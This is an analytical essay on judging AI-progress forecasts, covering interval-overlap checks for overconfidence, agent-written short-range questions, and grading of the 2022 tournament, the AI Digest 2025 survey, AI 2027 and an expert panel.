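Comparing different people's forecasts can sometimes reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known and without a trusted panel. Suppose one person's 90% interval for a benchmark score is 40 to 60 and another's is 70 to 90. The score can't fall in both, so the true chances that each interval contains it add up to at most 100%, but the two people's claims add up to 180%. At least one interval therefore has no more than a 50% chance of containing the score.

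With a larger group, the scorer counts how many intervals contain each possible result. The highest count is the largest number of forecasters who can be right.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a 90% interval. One interval question asked what share of participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) reports that the intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer with an interval from 0 to 100%.

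A single question like this isn't conclusive, because people who are well calibrated over many questions may all miss the same one. But if their intervals are right 90% of the time, then on average 10% of the group misses a question. Half or more of the group can therefore miss on at most a fifth of the questions, because half the group missing on a fifth of them already accounts for the full 10%. Carlini found signs of overconfidence on all the questions, so an unlucky choice of question is a poor explanation.

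This method detects overconfidence in a group but doesn't identify who is overconfident. It can also miss overconfidence, because a group whose narrow intervals all overlap will pass even if the result later falls outside every one of them. Carlini's respondents were readers of a personal website who chose to take part, so their overconfidence may not be typical of professional forecasters. If a scorer announced the check in advance, people could widen their intervals to pass it. The interval score from earlier sections penalises wider intervals, but only after the question resolves.

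### Generating more short-range questions

The most direct solution is to ask questions that resolve soon, and AI systems can now write and resolve them in bulk. Bosse and colleagues gave web-searching agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents checked each one for quality and ambiguity and assessed whether an AI could resolve it. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, written around the start of October 2025 and due to resolve by the end of December.

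Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro then ruled on each question, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors. Two gave the opposite of the right answer, and the other two ruled on questions that should have been annulled. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average, so the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

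With so many questions, small differences between models are detectable. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155, and GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of resamples. That result would be weaker evidence that GPT-5 forecasts better if many of the questions shared causes.

Even a low error rate matters for unlikely events. If 2% of rulings are reversed, an event with a true chance of 1% resolves yes about 3% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly said 1% looks overconfident. The agents had particular trouble confirming that something had not happened when it would not have been reported either way. Questions about results on obscure AI benchmarks would often have that problem. A forecaster can also learn the question writer's habits. In this set, questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved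 no. Someone who noticed this could score well on them without knowing anything about the institutions.

AI was not among the 12 topics the researchers identified in the set, so a scorer of AI forecasts would need different starting points. The easiest way to produce many AI questions is to ask whether the record on one benchmark will pass 50%, 52%, 54% and so on up to 88%, but a single number resolves all 20 questions. If the record passes 70%, it has also passed every lower threshold, so there are only 21 possible sets of answers instead of more than a million.

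Suppose the record is equally likely to pass any number of the thresholds from zero to 20. The number passed then has a variance of 36.7, compared with 3.5 for 20 independent questions with the same probabilities. The effective number of questions is therefore 20 × 3.5/36.7, or about 1.9, and under this assumption it stays below 2 however many thresholds the scorer adds. Averaging the Brier scores over the thresholds is still useful, but the average approximates the CRPS for a single result. Asking how much the record will change each quarter gives a new outcome each quarter.

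### From short range to long range

This helps with forecasts for 2040 only if short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, and there is little evidence on whether it does. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so it could not help settle their disagreements. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, points to only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and that study included only human forecasters.

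Skill may not carry over between subjects either. According to the same blog, the best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions as well as top humans or better, but both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In one of the blog's examples, a forecast from summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Some experts regard such misses as one large correlated error, after which the usual methods may work again. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, is the wrong method for AI. If they are right, a good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence of how well someone can forecast AI, even one year ahead.

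A scorer can learn more about a long-range forecast by choosing short-range questions that are closely connected to it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend groups of early indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other. In 2015, experts nominated three such indicators for a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. The simplest groups rely on experts' hunches about which indicators matter, so a forecaster who predicts every indicator correctly may still be wrong about 2040 if the hunches were wrong.

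## Applying the steps to published AI forecasts

Researchers have been collecting forecasts of AI milestones for about a decade, and enough have now resolved to apply all the steps to real records. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and discussed whether they could foresee AI progress at all, given that experts on politics had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been fairly regular, as had AI's progress in games and computer vision, so researchers might do well by following the trends. Levermore later checked 32 tasks from the survey and found that AI had achieved about as many as the researchers expected, but their Brier score was barely better than the base rate's.

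Metaculus and the AI Index, a yearly report of AI statistics from Stanford, ran a 100-question tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 that drew about 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the crowd, well below the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Many of the questions were still open at the time, so this score fails the check for selection. On the 64 resolved AI questions mentioned in the first section, Metaculus's crowd scored 0.207. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the early score was too favorable, but questions that resolve within a year are often easier.

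### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, all superforecasters or domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute drew its main findings on AI from the four results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

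Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change baseline must have gained its advantage on subjects other than AI benchmarks, where scores rose further than either group expected. Comparing participants with that baseline is therefore a poor guide to how well they forecast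 AI. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. They split participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so any correlation between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk is probably small. The correlation with skill could be larger, because accuracy on 38 related questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only 30% of the variation in participants' scores came from skill, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to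 one of 0.27 between skill and beliefs about risk. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

The best-supported finding after these checks is that, in 2022, both groups expected too little from AI. The organisers fixed the questions in advance, both groups gave each of the four results a probability below 50%, and a company's decision to attempt the Olympiad can explain only one of them. The claim that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters is much weaker, because its e-value falls from 65 to 2.9 if the results may depend on each other in any way.

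### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted 421 participants, most of them recruited through the newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

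Ten of the survey's 11 questions resolved. Four concerned OpenAI's risk levels, which the section on steering covered. The table shows the five benchmarks and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Measure | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that were right |
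|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

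The median benchmark forecasts were good, missing by 10 points on average across the four tests scored in percentages. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have missed by 30. Most of that advantage came from Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the median missed by 7 points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. When Epoch AI ran many different models on that test, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

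The FrontierMath forecast looks like the best in the table because two opposite errors partly cancelled. The median of answers given before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of later answers was about 10% too high. Pooling answers from two groups with different information can produce an accurate median that neither group would have given.

The intervals also look well calibrated, though this is uncertain. On the five benchmarks, 81% of 684 intervals contained the result. Because all 684 concern the same five results, I used one average per benchmark to calculate the margin of error, which is about 9 points, or a range from 72% to 91%. Treating the intervals as independent would give a margin of only 3 points. Fewer than 40% of the respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch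 AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

Respondents did much worse on the two questions about the wider world. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of the reason was that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the better figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change from 0.45% would have been much closer.

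Several of these outcomes could be steered, since labs train for SWE-bench Verified and choose which scores to publish, and OSWorld's owners changed most of its tasks. Even so, the median benchmark forecasts don't look lucky, because they were closer to the outcomes than a forecast of no change on all five tests, whichever OSWorld result is used.

### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026 the group graded 15 of its own numerical predictions for 2025. For each one it estimated the pace of real events relative to the scenario, so 50% means they moved half as fast as predicted.

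Predictions in a scenario don't come with probabilities, so a scorer can't calculate a Brier score or test their calibration. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario was the authors' most likely path, which was earlier than their median. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 100%, even if their full distributions were right.

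The group got its headline figure of about 65% by averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging across categories. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the seven about computing power mostly came out as predicted. If those seven had averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

The group prefers the category figure because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That argument is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had committed to it before seeing the grades. At least the choice makes the group's own predictions look worse. It also affects the group's later forecasts. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would end in late 2028 at 75% and in mid-2028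 at 84%. The group expects slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the leading company in the scenario reached that valuation in June.

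The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model. It grew at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. A scorer should use the published graph because that is the forecast readers saw, but the 104% figure is still useful for judging the model.

The outcomes are also uncertain. The group's best guess is that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, but companies keep such information secret. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research did badly mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these are even harder to grade. One reader objected that the scenario described models as "frequently updated" without defining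 "frequently".

Every way of averaging gives a pace below 100%, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on the weights and on the authors' grading of their own work, and it covers less than a year. Todd reports a later estimate of 70–90%, and in September 2026 the largest AI company's revenue was about $65 billion, far above the $38 billion in the scenario.

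### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger and more varied than AI Digest's respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For most numerical questions, each person gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

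People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that often focuses on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed.

The panel's capability questions have dates from the end of 2025 onwards, so only a few have closed. Here are five forecasts for which there is already relevant evidence:

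| Question | Experts' median | Result so far | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% | yes |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | no |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | no |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | no |
| Longest tasks on METR's test, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | no |

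The closed question is the least severe miss on the two benchmarks. The typical expert's middle 50% range for FrontierMath, 23.3% to 41.3%, just included the result of 40.7%. The experts look worse as a group, because at least three-quarters of them gave a median forecast of 37.5% or less.

The forecasts look worse on the open questions, but until the deadline we can only find out that a forecast was too low, not that it was too high. This is because each question asks for the best result by a certain date, and a record can't fall. Once AI has scored 94%, for example, a forecast of 55% for 2027 is certain to be too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but that question was still open when the review appeared in October. Counting only the forecasts already proved too low therefore has the same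 bias as counting only the milestones that have happened.

The tests also have flaws. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the experts forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 soon afterwards scored 33%, the level experts had expected for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a few lucky solutions could change the score a lot. The problems also change over time, and Todd gives a record of 53% by the end of 2025, though both reported scores are far above the 14% forecast.

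FrontierMath also changed when its owner corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that solves a problem correctly still loses the mark if the official answer is wrong, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. The forecasters had been predicting scores on the old version. Metaculus annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* that covered FrontierMath's hardest tier, which asked about scores before September 2026. The panel's question covers the three easier tiers, and the institute will have to decide whether scores on the corrected problems count.

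A misleading baseline can make an overestimate of growth look like an underestimate. Todd reports that most forecasters expected generative AI to assist about 4% of US work hours by the end of 2025, and that the result was 5.7%. The organisers had told the panel that the 2024 figure was 2%, so the forecasters expected use to double. That figure came from an early version of a study, and the later version implies 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, use grew by only about 40%, and the forecasters overestimated growth even though they underestimated the level.

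### Did nearly everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Experts on one panel had given a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

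A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold came true. The failures included claims that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make AI look overhyped even if typical forecasts are too cautious. Five outcomes are also too few to give a useful success rate, since the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

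The 2025 survey is harder to reconcile with Todd's conclusion, because its benchmark medians were mostly close and one of them was too high. Much of the difference comes from timing, since the survey ended before most of the progress that surprised people in 2026. Between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, FrontierMath scores rose from 24% to 41%, which means the odds of solving a problem roughly doubled. In the next nine months the odds rose about 23-fold, although the corrections to the test may account for part of that.

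The survey's respondents also expected unusually fast AI progress. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, though the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). On FrontierMath for the end of 2025, the survey's median was nine points above the panel's, and five of those points might come from the different starting figures the two groups were given. After o3, the survey listed a current record of 24%, from OpenAI's own test, while the panel saw 19%, from Epoch AI's.

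Todd's conclusion seems right for mathematics and coding in 2026, and for revenue. It is less convincing about AI forecasts in general, because it relies partly on open questions that could only have shown underestimates so far. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

### Many errors or one?

Forecasters have a deep and general bias if every underestimate is a separate mistake, but if they all come from one mistake, fixing it might be enough. A simple first step is to count how often the median forecast was too low, using only results that would have been known whichever way they went. This excludes the panel's open questions and the Olympiad, which resolved early only because AI won gold early. Eight benchmark scores remain, three from the 2022 tournament and five from the 2025 survey, and the median was too low on seven of them.

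If the medians were unbiased and the results independent, seven or more of the eight medians would be too low 3.5% of the time. But the misses on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were tiny, and without them the count is five out of six. Five or more out of six would be too low by chance 11% of the time. If each set of forecasts counts as a single observation, because everyone in it faced the same surprises, there are only two observations, and both would be too low by chance 25% of the time.

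The size of the misses can also be used to test for a shared error about the pace of AI. Such an error should shift the forecasts for every benchmark in the same direction. On the survey's four percentage tests, the ratio of the actual odds to the forecast odds was 2.8 for Cybench, 1.8 for OSWorld, 1.03 for FrontierMath and 0.6 for SWE-bench Verified. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.9. The ratios show no clear sign of a shared error in that year, but four results are too few to rule one out.

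The revenue results show that forecasters made at least two errors. The same people who forecast the benchmarks well were wrong about revenue by a factor of almost two. *AI 2027* predicted faster benchmark progress than occurred, but slightly too little revenue. A single mistake about how fast AI was improving would not produce either result.

One error, about the pace of AI progress, explains a lot about the large misses of 2026, though. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters had to guess whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one. Todd often chose a point halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also expected benchmark scores to rise by similar numbers of points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, the forecasts improved, as we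 would expect if a few shared errors had caused many misses. However, this is one person's account of their own record.

The errors of 2021–2023 lasted longer in some groups than in others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated in Steinhardt's forecasting project. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. An unforeseeable surprise would have affected every group and then passed, so the superforecasters probably also had a problem with their method.

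A few shared errors explain these results better than either extreme does. Forecasters in 2022 expected too little from language models, many in 2025 expected the faster trend to fade, and most underestimated revenue throughout. A scorer should count these errors as roughly three pieces of evidence, however many benchmarks and forecasters each one involves.

### A model scoring report

The 2025 survey makes the best worked example because it had one scoring date and a published result for nearly every question. The report below scores the median respondent. The questions and scoring date were fixed in advance, but the error measures and baselines used here were not, as noted in the report. A scorer starting a new contest could fill in the first seven lines before the first question resolves.

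| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Median of up to 421 respondents, mostly recruited by AI Digest |
| Date of forecasts | From late 2024, with about a third of answers before o3 |
| Questions | 11: five benchmarks, four OpenAI risk levels, revenue and public concern |
| Scoring date | 31 December 2025 for every question |
| Resolver | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who also took part |
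| Scores | Absolute error for benchmarks, ratio for revenue and public concern, Brier score for risk levels (all chosen afterwards) |
| Baselines | No change since o3 for numbers, 50% for yes/no questions (chosen afterwards) |
| Resolved | Ten questions, with one void because OpenAI removed the category |
| Benchmarks | Average error of 10 points on four tests, against 30 for no change; error of 0.03 on RE-Bench, against 0.52 |
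| Revenue | Too low by a factor of 1.9, against 4.8 for no change from the corrected starting figure |
| Public concern | Too high by a factor of 3.2; no change was too low by a factor of 1.4 |
| Risk levels | Brier score of 0.26 on three questions, against 0.25 for always saying 50% |
| Calibration | 80% intervals were right 81% of the time on benchmarks (95% interval 72–91%) and 65% on revenue and public concern |
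| Dependence | The five benchmarks count as 5 independent questions if *r* = 0, as 2.8 if *r* = 0.2 and as 1.7 if *r* = 0.5 |
| Disputed outcomes | Risk-level score falls to 0.14 if the disputed "yes" is void; benchmark error falls to 8.5 points with the earlier OSWorld result |
| Checks before resolution | Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the estimated maximum possible score |
| Missing | A trend baseline fixed in advance, and joint forecasts |
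| Finding | Better than no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but worse on public concern; revenue far too low; no clear lean towards fast or slow benchmark progress |
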